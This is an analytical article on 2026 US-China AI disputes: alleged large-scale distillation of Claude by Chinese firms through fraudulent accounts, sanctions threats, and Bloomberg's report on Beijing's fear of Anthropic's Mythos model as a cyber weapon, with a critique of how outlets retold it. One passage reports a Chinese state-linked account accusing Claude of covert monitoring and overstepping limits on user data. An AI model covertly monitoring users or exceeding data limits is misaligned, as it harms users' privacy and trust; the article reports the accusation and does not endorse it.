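Anthropic had been complaining for months about Chinese companies accessing its other models. To distill a model, a developer sends a stronger one (the teacher) a very large number of prompts, stores the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to answer in the same way. The student acquires much of the teacher's behavior without repeating the teacher's training. Distillation requires only the answers, which anyone with an account can collect, so keeping the teacher's parameters private does not prevent it.

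Developers often distil their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. Anthropic acknowledged this in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), but it complained that three Chinese developers had distilled Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking its terms of service and its ban on users in China. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

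In April the White House accused China of stealing American AI developers' work on an industrial scale. A Chinese spokesman rejected this and told the United States to "discard prejudice", PBS reported. That same week the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to identify and punish foreigners who extract the abilities of closed American models.

The accusation against Alibaba was larger. In a letter to two senators dated June 10, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported the letter for Reuters. Alibaba did not immediately respond. The figures come only from Anthropic. If they are right, the operators averaged about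 640,000 exchanges a day but only about 25 per account, which would not look odd for a busy programmer. That would explain why they needed so many accounts.

Anthropic's letter to the senators said that distillation was helping China approach the capabilities of Mythos Preview. But Alibaba was presumably copying weaker versions of Claude rather than Mythos itself, because the alleged campaign ended four days before Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, and only vetted organizations had access to Mythos Preview.

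### Moonshot's Kimi K3

On July 16 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that can take in about a million tokens at once. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in blind tests run by the evaluator Arena preferred K3's front-end coding (building what users see on a web page) to that of every leading American model, including Fable 5. On Arena's broader text ranking, K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Moonshot said K3's overall performance still trailed both Fable 5 and Sol. It promised to publish the model's weights on July 27.

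On July 22 Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He gave no details of how the government knew, and Moonshot did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment for its article *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's. Arena chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

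The dates limit how much of Kratsios's accusation can be true. Fable 5 was available from June 9 to June 12 and again from July 1, so Moonshot had less than three weeks to query it before K3 came out. Training a model of that size from scratch takes longer than that, so most of K3's training must have taken place before Fable 5 was released. Moonshot could still have used Fable 5's answers to refine a nearly finished model, and it could have been distilling older versions of Claude for much longer, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

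K3 was also well behind in hacking. On July 23, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the results of a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Given 41 known vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's engine for running code from web pages, the strongest American models turned an average of 20 into exploits that let an attacker run any code, while K3 produced no such exploits. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying, so it could be dangerous to a small, badly defended network.

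The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary Fable 5 customers can't switch them off, so anyone distilling the model would have collected few of its best answers about hacking. K3's results are about what one would expect from a strong general model that was never trained on Mythos's answers, whether or not Moonshot distilled Fable 5.

### Sanctions and "all measures necessary"

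On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine prominent Chinese open-weight models for stolen intellectual property and had "the ability to sanction" their makers, SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported. He then wrote on X that the penalties could include placement on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations subject to trade restrictions. The threat applied to covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explained that the administration was trying to punish such copying without outlawing distillation itself or the open models that many American businesses use.

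Some Americans thought the accusation hypocritical. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had written in June that it was ironic for AI companies to claim fair use when they train on public data and then restrict distillation of their models. SiliconANGLE also brought up the $1.5 billion that Anthropic had agreed to pay authors after a judge ruled that it had illegally downloaded and stored their books. Anthropic's own copying makes it a less sympathetic victim, but it has no bearing on whether Moonshot opened fraudulent accounts.

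China's Ministry of Commerce replied on July 27, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing and called them "hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere". It argued that the short interval between American and Chinese releases was a reason to doubt that Chinese companies relied on distillation. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese models. It said China would take "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed its interests.

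In its statement, the ministry came close to denying that Moonshot distilled Fable 5 but never did so outright. It may not have known whether Moonshot had. Its threat, like Bessent's, was conditional, and it ended the statement by asking for more dialogue on AI. In September, Washington widened the accusation to six Chinese companies.

### How retaliation worked that summer

The Chinese government had already shown in June how it might carry out such a threat. On June 8 the Pentagon added more than 60 firms to its list of "Chinese military companies", including Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to the research firm Trivium China. Alibaba is challenging the designation. Beijing then imposed export controls on two American rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic devices.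 InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of Bloomberg's August report, presents the controls as a response to the Pentagon's list.

Neither American company was connected to Alibaba or worked in AI. Beijing had responded to a measure against its technology and car companies by acting in an industry where the United States depends on China. A promise of "all measures necessary" could therefore mean measures against companies other than Anthropic or OpenAI, and American officials had to consider how sanctions on Moonshot might hurt manufacturers that needed magnets.

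They seem to have been considering such consequences already. Freifeld reported that the Commerce Department had held off from blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, although an interagency committee had judged the company a security risk. Bessent was threatening to use the department's export blacklist, but by mid-July the department had added nobody to it since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a CSIS count cited by S&P Global. The two governments had also agreed to a 12-month truce over tariffs and rare earths that October.

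### The call between He, Bessent and Greer

In late July Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke by video with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, for more than an hour to prepare for Xi's visit. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* described the call as cordial. Bessent said he had stressed that Beijing must meet its commitments on rare earths and American farm products, and that the officials had discussed new boards for trade and investment. But a source familiar with the talks said China's "continued escalations will have consequences". The same week, the administration announced plans to ban Chinese robots and power inverters.

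He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about recent American economic and trade restrictions without specifying which, according to InternetUA. Neither government's summary of the call mentioned AI.

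## The Bloomberg report of August 4, 2026

Bloomberg published its article on Beijing's private worries on August 4 under the headline "China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi". Almost everything new in it about Beijing came from unnamed people. The two people who commented by name were a professor in Shanghai and a White House spokesperson.

The Ukrainian news agency UNN translated the article at length, and InternetUA reprinted the translation. The translation is reliable on who claimed what, but not on Bloomberg's exact wording. For instance, it says Scott Bessent imposed sanctions in July, when he had only threatened them. OODA Loop's short brief, *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, reproduces the article's opening, which gives the two central claims in Bloomberg's original English.

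### The fear of a weapon

The unnamed people told Bloomberg that officials in Beijing were concerned about the cyber capabilities of Mythos and other American frontier models, and saw the potential for such models "to be used as an offensive weapon". The report opened by describing a worry that Mythos "could be wielded against the world's second-biggest economy".

Neither phrase identifies the attacker. "Offensive weapon" suggests a state, most obviously the United States, but a criminal gang with a stolen login could also use Mythos against China. The difference matters for the talks the two governments were planning, because an official who feared American intelligence agencies would want limits on what governments may do with these models, while one who feared criminals would want Anthropic to guard Mythos more closely, roughly as Bessent had proposed in May.

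Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were worried about what Mythos and models from other American developers could do, although the headline named only Mythos. It did not report that anyone had used Mythos against China, that the officials had detected an attempt, or that they had evidence Washington was planning one.

The White House did not address the fear. Its spokesperson, Liz Huston, said the administration was committed to innovation that would extend America's lead over the rest of the world, according to a summary in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. She may have been answering a question about AI policy in general. Still, a promise to extend that lead would not have done much to reassure a Chinese official worried about American models.

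The claim has some earlier support, though that is also second-hand. In May, Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk about officials who seemed shaken by Mythos and others who thought they had it under control. The headline's "more anxious" implies that the mood had worsened since then. The relaxed officials may have changed their minds, but it is just as possible that Bloomberg's sources dealt mainly with the worried ones.

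Public criticism of Anthropic in China is weak evidence of concern over Mythos itself. The June article in Science and Technology Daily accused the company of belittling Chinese developers to raise its own standing and of trying to weaken its competitors. It compared Anthropic's policy paper to a lobbying document. On August 30, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, accused Claude of covert monitoring and of overstepping limits on user data. These complaints portray Anthropic as greedy or intrusive, but they don't imply that Mythos was a weapon.

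That is weak evidence against Bloomberg's account, because a government that thinks its networks are exposed has good reason not to announce it. But the claim then depends heavily on the unnamed people. Bloomberg repeated the claim on August 31, citing only its own previous reporting, in a story that Deccan Chronicle republished as *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

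### The complaint about access

According to the same people, the officials questioned why Anthropic was denying China access to the systems "for normal purposes". Anthropic had answered this publicly in September 2025, citing the Chinese state's power over companies. The officials presumably knew this, so their question sounds more like a protest than a request for information.

It is not clear which systems they meant. If they meant only Mythos, they were asking for something that ordinary American businesses could not buy either. The complaint makes more sense if it included Fable 5 or the whole Claude family.

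Chinese companies wanted Claude for ordinary work. In early July, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described reports that Ant Group and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, had been using the models through overseas entities and cloud services. Anthropic was stepping up efforts to detect this. The timing may help explain the complaint, since companies that had worked around the ban for months now risked losing access. But nobody has reported that either company took the matter to the government.

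However, the best-known Chinese request, which Telecomlive reported was made in Singapore, was for Mythos itself. The US officials who believed Beijing was behind it were also unnamed, but they were talking to a different newspaper about a specific event. Analysts at IDC and a state think tank had also complained openly that China was being shut out. Of Bloomberg's claims about what Chinese officials thought, the complaint about access therefore has the most support from other sources, though exactly what the officials wanted is unclear.

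### Wu Xinbo on customer data

Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, was the only Chinese person Bloomberg quoted by name on these worries. He considered the concern about Anthropic part of a wider concern that American AI companies can collect their customers' data and share it with the US government or military. He found it quite understandable that people in China saw a growing challenge to national security, and he thought China had to be careful.

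The unnamed people described a different danger, in which somebody uses Mythos to break into Chinese systems from outside, whether or not anyone in China has ever used an Anthropic product. The danger Wu describes is to customers, who often attach source code, contracts or internal documents to their requests to a closed model. The developer can read or store that material and might pass it on. This requires no hacking and could happen as easily with a fairly weak model as with Mythos.

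Anthropic refuses to have Chinese customers, so if data collection is the main danger, its ban protects China from some of it. Wu's argument still applies to Chinese companies that use Claude despite the ban, and Bloomberg wrote in its August 31 story that the ban did not seem to have stopped them effectively. The argument also applies to foreign suppliers and partners that hold Chinese data and use Claude legitimately.

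Anthropic had justified that ban with much the same reasoning about China, and American officials had long used it against Chinese technology companies. Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* describes Chinese analysts who turned the argument against the United States, asking how far anyone should trust a company's technology if a government has the legal power to compel access to it. One of them, Gao Lingyun, argued that a government loses moral authority when it defines national security arbitrarily.

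The comparison is partly fair. American authorities can also order companies to hand over data, and in June Anthropic had promised the US government early access to new models. But letting officials test a model is different from giving them customers' files, and Wu offered no example of an AI company that had handed over such files.

Anthropic was also challenging the administration in court over a ban on its technology in the federal government. Officials had imposed the ban in response to the company's insistence on extra safeguards for military use of its models. A Chinese reader could take this as evidence that Anthropic does not simply do what the Pentagon wants. A more suspicious reader could reply that the government had shown how hard it would pressure a company that resisted, and that Anthropic's good intentions might not matter in the end. The suspicious reader has a point, but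 Anthropic was able to take its government to court, and it had argued for excluding Chinese companies because they could not easily refuse theirs.

Wu is a scholar at a leading state university, and Bloomberg did not present him as a government spokesman. His comment shows that a well-known specialist was willing to defend the worry in public. It doesn't confirm what the unnamed people said about officials, since he was talking about data and they were talking about cyber weapons. Yuyuantantian's accusations at the end of August were much closer to Wu's argument than to the unnamed people's account.

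### Whether the complaints fit together

There is no contradiction in calling a general-purpose model a weapon and complaining that its maker won't sell it to you. An official could fear what an American agency might do with the model and still want a factory in Shenzhen to be able to use it. The two governments already argue about chips this way. Washington restricts sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China because of what the Chinese military might do with them, and Beijing objects on behalf of businesses that want them for ordinary work.

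The fear could even be a reason for wanting access, if China hoped to check its own software for security flaws as Project Glasswing's members do. But "normal purposes" would be a strange way to describe that work. Asking for access to defend themselves would also have given the officials a stronger case, and Bloomberg's sources would probably have mentioned it.

Anthropic's refusal may also have made the fear worse. The company sold its models across much of the world but excluded China by name, and it campaigned for tighter controls on chips. In the week before the article, Amodei had called the Chinese Communist Party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments, as The Next Web also noted, and had warned that advanced Chinese AI could endanger American military superiority. A Chinese official who read all this might reasonably wonder what the company's best model was for.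 If so, the question about access was partly an expression of distrust.

The complaint about access is much harder to reconcile with Wu's argument. If American AI companies might pass customers' data to the US military, Beijing should not want Chinese businesses to become their customers, and it should welcome Anthropic's refusal to serve them. Someone could hold both positions by wanting access only if the model ran on servers in China, but Anthropic would be very unlikely to agree to that, and Bloomberg did not report that anyone had proposed it.

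The simplest explanation is that different people held the different views. An economic ministry hears from companies that want the best programming tools, while a security agency worries about where those companies' data goes. Wu was speaking for himself, and although Bloomberg attributed both the fear and the complaint to "officials in Beijing", the two may have come from different officials.

Beijing was not demanding that everyone have access to every model. Bloomberg noted that Chinese officials had been talking to Alibaba and other Chinese developers about reducing the risks of their own increasingly powerful models. In late July, Yuyuantantian had suggested releasing future models in tiers, with access depending on how capable and dangerous each one was. Anthropic was already doing something similar with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If the account reflected official thinking, as it often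 does, Beijing could accept that some models need restrictions. It was objecting to a rule that excludes Chinese users from even the safest tier. Anthropic would reply that the Chinese state's power over its companies is itself one of the risks.

### Beijing's plans before the summit

The people told Bloomberg that China wanted to keep relations fairly warm before Xi's visit on September 24. They said it was seeking a "win-win" approach, in The Next Web's English wording, to the AI talks expected before the leaders met. The talks had no date yet. Bloomberg had reported separately that Chinese officials were still trying in July to find out the agenda, partly to decide whom to send.

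On August 5, the day after the article, China restricted exports of drones to the United States and banned dealings with six American entities, Fortune (2026) reported. The Commerce Ministry said it was responding to recent American measures, including a ban on imports of Chinese drones and the addition of 43 Chinese companies to a forced-labor blacklist. A news digest from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, lists an August 4 Reuters story about another American measure, a planned ban on Chinese data center devices.

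But Beijing could retaliate over drones and still want Xi's visit to go well. Semafor's *The US and China are driven by their own insecurities* argued on August 10 that none of these disputes was serious enough to derail the summit, and that the two sides might reverse their latest measures, as they had before. China was responding to American restrictions that had already taken effect, whereas Bessent had so far only threatened sanctions over AI. This is consistent with what Bloomberg's sources said about Beijing's intentions toward the AI companies.

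They said Beijing was not preparing any immediate action against Anthropic or other American developers. Officials were working out possible responses in case the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. The options included sanctions and adding American AI companies to one of China's lists of restricted entities.

Much of this was already clear from the Commerce Ministry's threat of July 27 and the controls China had imposed in June. Bloomberg added that the targets might be American AI developers themselves. No Chinese official had said so publicly by then, so this part of the claim rests entirely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. It is plausible, since any competent ministry will list possible replies when another government threatens sanctions, though most of them are never used.

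Trump was also undecided about controls on American AI companies. He had told reporters in the Oval Office the week before that the government had to be careful "in both ways", because restricting those companies too much could leave them behind China. Beijing could infer little from this about how he would treat Moonshot or Alibaba.

### What a Chinese listing would do

China has several lists that could serve the purpose, and Bloomberg's sources did not specify one. They have different effects:

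- The export control list cuts a company off from Chinese dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. China added ten American companies on June 22, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Tao and Qi (2026), in *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*, explain that the ban also applies to people and institutions in other countries, who may not pass on dual-use items of Chinese origin. An exporter with a special need can ask the Commerce Ministry for permission.
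- The unreliable entity list can bar a foreign company from trading with China or making new investments there. Most of the companies on it are in defense, but in October 2025 China added a firm that sells analysis of the semiconductor industry, according to Ji and Ma, in *China sanctions US defence firms, chip data provider in latest curbs*. That is probably the closest precedent for listing an AI developer, since the firm sells information and doesn't make weapons.
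- A procurement ban stops Chinese public bodies from buying a company's products. The Finance Ministry imposed one on 46 American companies, also on June 22. It exempted American-owned businesses established in China, according to the text in Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations*.

Bloomberg expected any sanctions to have little immediate commercial effect. Anthropic has no business or sales in China, and a procurement ban would forbid Chinese public bodies from buying something the company already refuses to sell them.

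Over time, an export control listing might cause more trouble. Anthropic needs enormous numbers of servers, and data centers contain parts and materials from China. If Beijing interpreted the ban broadly, suppliers in other countries might hesitate to build anything for Anthropic that contained Chinese dual-use components. But much of the hardware belongs to Anthropic's cloud partners, which would not be on the list. Beijing would probably have to target those partners or their equipment makers to interrupt the supply of computing power. That would also hurt Chinese exporters and be hard to combine with a friendly summit.

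Beijing has more reason to resent Anthropic than any other company, but Anthropic is among the least vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. A listing could do more damage to an American AI developer with staff, suppliers or advertisers in China.

Washington eventually acted against Chinese AI companies. On October 19 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected with Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex*, 2026). One of the five was Ding's start-up, which he had said could reproduce Google's AI computing infrastructure. The administration also barred civilian federal agencies from using DeepSeek's products, according to Zhang (*China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, 2026).

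China's Commerce Ministry objected to both measures on October 20. It urged Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue and promised "all necessary measures" without naming any, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). On November 17 the ministry again threatened countermeasures, this time over restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It did not name an American AI developer as a target on either occasion.

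Bloomberg's sources may still have been right about the plans. They had described options, and Beijing may have decided that the October measures were too small to justify using them. The sanctions were over an old theft from Google, and the procurement ban affected only civilian agencies. Neither was the penalty for distillation that Bessent had threatened in July. But the October response suggests that Beijing was never going to list an American AI company automatically.

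### Who the "people familiar" might be

Bloomberg attributed its report to "people familiar with the matter", who asked for anonymity because they were "discussing sensitive matters". That description does not show whether they were Chinese or American, or whether they worked for a government. They could have been Chinese officials describing their own views, academics who advise those officials, executives who had met them, or foreign diplomats who had heard their complaints.

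Bloomberg has sometimes been more precise about its sources. In March, Bloomberg Government's *China Irked by Last Minute Scramble to Plan Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) attributed one Chinese frustration to "one person familiar with the preparations" and another to "a separate person", so readers could see that each claim came from a single source. In August, Bloomberg credited all the claims to the same uncounted group, so readers can't tell whether every source confirmed every claim or each supplied only some of them.

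This matters because the claims cover the work of several parts of the Chinese government. The Commerce Ministry runs the export control list, the Foreign Ministry prepares summits, and the security agencies and the internet regulator deal with cyberattacks. Someone who knew the Commerce Ministry's options might know little about the security agencies' view of Mythos. The article also does not indicate how many officials were worried, how senior they were, or whether Xi shared their concern or intended to raise it with Trump.

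The account of Beijing's plans would have suited Beijing, because Washington learned from it that China wanted a pleasant summit, did not intend to move first, and would be ready to respond if the United States sanctioned Chinese AI companies. China had reason to think such warnings worked. In September 2025 the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, and Beijing replied with worldwide controls on products containing Chinese rare earths. Within weeks the two sides agreed to a truce. CSIS's *A Confident Beijing Welcomes President Trump* concluded that the episode had confirmed Beijing's view that it could successfully resist Trump.

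Other people might have wanted the story out too. American businesses that use Chinese open-weight models had an interest in making sanctions look costly, and supporters of tighter controls could cite Chinese anxiety as proof that an American lead was worth protecting. Or perhaps nobody planned it, and reporters preparing for a summit asked their contacts what was bothering Beijing. No public evidence supports any of these explanations.

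The fear of Mythos is harder to explain as a deliberate message from Beijing, because disclosing it showed Washington that Chinese officials took Anthropic's model seriously and doubted their own defenses. Governments don't usually want a rival to know that seven weeks before a summit. The disclosure could still help China present itself as a potential victim of hacking, after years of American accusations that it was the main culprit.

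## How the report was retold abroad

News outlets in Europe and Asia began retelling Bloomberg's story the day it came out. None added its own reporting about Beijing, so the retellings are not further evidence that the claims were true. Several outlets also changed the claims, and a Hong Kong commentary later in August described a feared attack as already under way.

### Who picked it up

UNN also published its long Ukrainian translation in English and Russian, and InternetUA had reposted the Ukrainian text by 23:20 that day. The Next Web, a European technology site, wrote a shorter account that included a lot of its own commentary. In the United States, OODA Loop, a site for security professionals, reprinted only the opening paragraph, which mentioned the fear and the complaint over access but not that Beijing was planning no immediate action.

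In Hong Kong, The Standard ran a short version in English, and Now Finance's *AI丨中國憂Mythos等模型或被用作進攻性武器* carried a short Chinese one from the Hong Kong Economic Journal, a financial newspaper. Both versions, like The Next Web's, left out Wu Xinbo's comment, the officials' talks with Alibaba about the risks of its models, and Yuyuantantian's suggestion of releasing models in tiers. Without those passages, Beijing seems to object to American restrictions but not to worry about powerful Chinese models, which is not what Bloomberg reported.

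No version from mainland China or Taiwan has surfaced. No Indian outlet seems to have run the August 4 article in English, although the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle carried Bloomberg's August 31 story, which repeated the article's main claims. It is unclear whether newspapers in Japan or Russia covered the report in their own languages. The Russian state outlet Sputnik covered a later dispute over an essay by Dario Amodei in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

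### Which models Beijing feared

Bloomberg wrote that officials were concerned about Mythos and other frontier models "developed by U.S. companies". The Standard narrowed this to "Mythos and other AI models developed by the US AI startup Anthropic", which makes Beijing's problem look much smaller. If officials feared only Anthropic's models, a change of policy or management there might reassure them, but punishing the company would not address a broader fear of the American lead in AI.

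The mistake probably came from translation. Now Finance's Chinese text literally reads "Anthropic-developed Mythos and other frontier AI models", and the grammar leaves unclear whether Anthropic developed only Mythos or all of the models. The phrase also omits Bloomberg's reference to US companies, which would have made this clear.

The Standard's article makes nearly the same points in the same order and ends with the same White House comment. It quotes Liz Huston calling the administration "firmly committed to innovation", which is close to the Chinese wording. UNN has her saying that the administration is doubling its efforts, which sounds more like an American spokesperson "doubling down". The Standard therefore probably worked from a Chinese text like Now Finance's rather than from Bloomberg's English.

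The Next Web narrowed the fear even further, to "one closed American model" in its headline, and the article twice called Mythos the model or system that China feared most. Bloomberg's sources had not ranked the models. They may well have been most worried about Mythos, since Bloomberg named no other model in its headline or opening. But Scott Bessent had said in May that he expected similar leaps from Google and OpenAI, so a Chinese official following the subject had little reason to worry about only one company.

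The Next Web also wrote that the officials "resent" Anthropic's refusal to give China access. Bloomberg wrote that they "question" it, and the Ukrainian and Chinese translations stay close to that wording. Resentment is a fair guess at how the officials felt, but someone can question a refusal because they want to buy the product, think the rule is unfair, or suspect the seller's motives.

### From a conditional plan to a countermeasures list

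Bloomberg's sources described plans that depended on the United States acting first. The Standard doesn't mention this condition until its fifth paragraph. Its opening sentence says that Chinese officials are worried about Anthropic's models and "mulling a countermeasures list", so a reader who stopped there would think China was preparing to punish somebody over Mythos.

The phrase "countermeasures list" appears to merge the possible responses officials were drafting with an existing list of restricted entities. One of those responses was to add American companies to that list. Bloomberg didn't report that anyone had drawn up a list of targets.

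UNN kept the condition in the summary at the top of its article, but it treated Bessent's threatened sanctions as already imposed. This mistake matters more than most slips in translation because it implies that China was holding back after a provocation. An attentive reader could have noticed the mistake, since in the next sentence China's Commerce Ministry responds to American "threats".

Let's Data Science, a site that summarizes AI news, gave the date of Bloomberg's article, August 4, as the date Chinese officials raised concerns. The officials had voiced them privately, at an unknown time, to people who later spoke to reporters. The date makes the concerns sound like a diplomatic protest, which Washington would have had to answer.

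### What the retellings added about Mythos

The newsletter AI Weekly described Mythos as a model trained to hunt zero-days, although Anthropic presents it as a general-purpose model. This description makes the fear of Mythos as a weapon seem obvious and the complaint about access seem absurd.

The Next Web supported its claim that the fear was "not abstract" by citing an assessment from "GovTech", a name that several organizations use. According to the article, Mythos had chained together hundreds of vulnerabilities and written working exploit code on its first attempt more than 83% of the time. The article doesn't explain which programs Mythos attacked or how hard they were to break. In July's joint British and American test, the strongest American models fully exploited only about half of the Chrome flaws. The two results don't contradict each other, because success rates depend heavily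 on the targets, but neither measures how often Mythos would get into a Chinese bank or power company.

The claim about hundreds of vulnerabilities also looks garbled. Anthropic had reported thousands of separate flaws but chains of only a few flaws each, and a hurried writer could easily confuse the two.

The Next Web wrote that Washington had cut off foreign access entirely in June, and presented this as further proof of the danger. American customers had lost access too, and the article didn't mention that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had withdrawn his order on June 30. UNN, following Bloomberg, explained that the shutdown was temporary and ended in a settlement.

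The Next Web gave a better reason for Beijing's distrust, Amodei's public hostility to the Chinese government, and concluded that the suspicion was "not imagined". His hostility can explain why officials distrusted Anthropic, but it is not evidence that anyone meant to use Mythos against China.

### No known answer from Beijing

There is no known reply from China's Foreign Ministry to the August report. UNN's long translation contains neither a comment from a Chinese ministry nor a note that one declined to comment, though UNN may have cut such a line.

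The ministry was willing to answer public statements from Anthropic. On September 14 it rejected Amodei's call for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, as the Associated Press reported in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Amodei had published that argument under his own name, so the ministry could reject it without risk. A question about the Bloomberg report would have been more awkward. Confirming the report would have meant admitting that officials were afraid of an American product, while a flat denial would have implied that Mythos was nothing to worry about. The lack of an answer is therefore weak evidence for or against the report, and reporters may not have asked.

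Chinese state media covered other AI disputes that week. On August 7, China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) attacked American politicians for suggesting, without evidence, that Beijing was behind local opposition to data centers. Its example was Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor who had claimed on Fox News that Chinese money was funding opposition groups in Utah. Fox later apologized on air. In its headline, the newspaper also accused Washington of blaming China while distilling Chinese models, much as the Commerce Ministry had in July. The article presented China as the victim of a false accusation, a more comfortable subject for a state newspaper than Chinese officials' fears.

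### "Algorithmic brinkmanship"

The Standard's unsigned commentary, *Algorithmic brinkmanship*, changed the story most. It is undated, but it refers to the September summit as "next month" and was online by August 11. It never mentions Mythos, Anthropic or Bloomberg. *Algorithmic brinkmanship* argues that AI has replaced tariffs as the main field of competition between the United States and China, and that the summit would test whether diplomacy could set basic limits before the competition got out of hand.

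The writer first argues that a split is widening in Washington between officials who want to restrict or ban businesses' use of Chinese open models and American developers who depend on those models. This is mostly right. In August, Semafor described the debate as "rancorous". *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026), from the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, reported talk of banning open-source models and an open letter published by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on July 24. It also supports the writer's claim that Chinese models had become popular with American businesses, reporting that companies were adopting GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, because it was cheap.

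Technology companies disagreed with each other as well as with the government. The Internet Governance Project also reported that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI had privately warned Washington that Chinese companies were catching up by distilling American models. Those two companies sell closed models that compete with the cheap Chinese ones, while Nvidia sells chips to almost anyone who wants to run a model. Bessent had aimed his threats at covert distillation rather than at open models as such, so the administration was not simply pushing for a ban.

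The writer then claims that Chinese cybersecurity authorities had raised "explicit concerns" after assessing that American AI systems "are being integrated into offensive cyber operations against China's critical infrastructure". Bloomberg's sources had described private worries among "officials in Beijing", not cybersecurity authorities, and said those officials saw only the potential for such use. The Standard had been careful on this point in its own news item, writing that the models "could potentially be used as offensive weapons".

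The writer may have had some other Chinese statement in mind, but doesn't cite one. The nearest support is an American report from three months earlier, Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). It said the National Security Agency, which carries out much of America's electronic spying, was already testing Mythos in May. It also said both governments were testing what frontier models could do in an attack, potentially against each other. That makes the Chinese fear reasonable, but testing a model is different from using it on a foreign power grid, and the commentary conflates the two.

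The writer then predicts a clash at the summit. Washington would want to limit China's access to advanced hardware and its collection of foreign data, while Beijing would be "focused on securing assurances" against cyber operations that use Western AI. Bloomberg's sources did not mention assurances, though it would make sense for a government that feared Mythos to want them, and Trump's remark in May that Xi had brought up American cyberattacks suggests that the subject mattered to Xi. The sources reported that Beijing wanted a "win-win" approach to the AI talks and questioned why it couldn't have access to the models. By leaving out the complaint about access, the commentary makes Beijing's position look simpler and more defensive than it was.

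The title doesn't fit the reported facts very well either. Brinkmanship means pushing a dispute toward disaster so that the other side gives way first. The two governments had threatened each other over AI, but each threat was conditional, and Bloomberg's sources said Beijing wanted a friendly atmosphere and was waiting to see what Washington did.

The Standard's article is more convincing on how hard any restraint would be to verify, especially when both governments believe that AI favors the attacker. It proposes formal protocols between the two countries on AI cyber operations and model safety. Semafor's *China's maritime playbook for AI*, also from August, argues that there is no prospect of anything like an arms control agreement on developing powerful models, because both governments regard leadership in AI as critical to their security and prosperity. The Standard's proposal is narrower,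 since a promise not to attack power stations with AI would leave both countries free to build whatever models they liked. Such a promise would also be harder to check than a limit on building models, because a government can estimate how many chips a rival has bought but can't see what the rival's hackers are asking a model to do.

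## China's support for open AI and its complaint about a closed model

The Next Web centered its account of the Bloomberg report on the fact that China promotes open, cheap and shared AI in its public diplomacy while its officials privately worry about an American model that is none of these things. It called the irony "hard to miss" but didn't explain whether the two positions conflict.

### What China gives away

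Most Chinese developers do publish their models' weights, and they charge little for hosted versions. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, includes a report that DeepSeek V4 matches OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on many tasks and costs hundreds of times less. That comparison is generous to V4, which a US government testing center put about eight months behind the leading American models, but many customers will accept that lag for the lower price.

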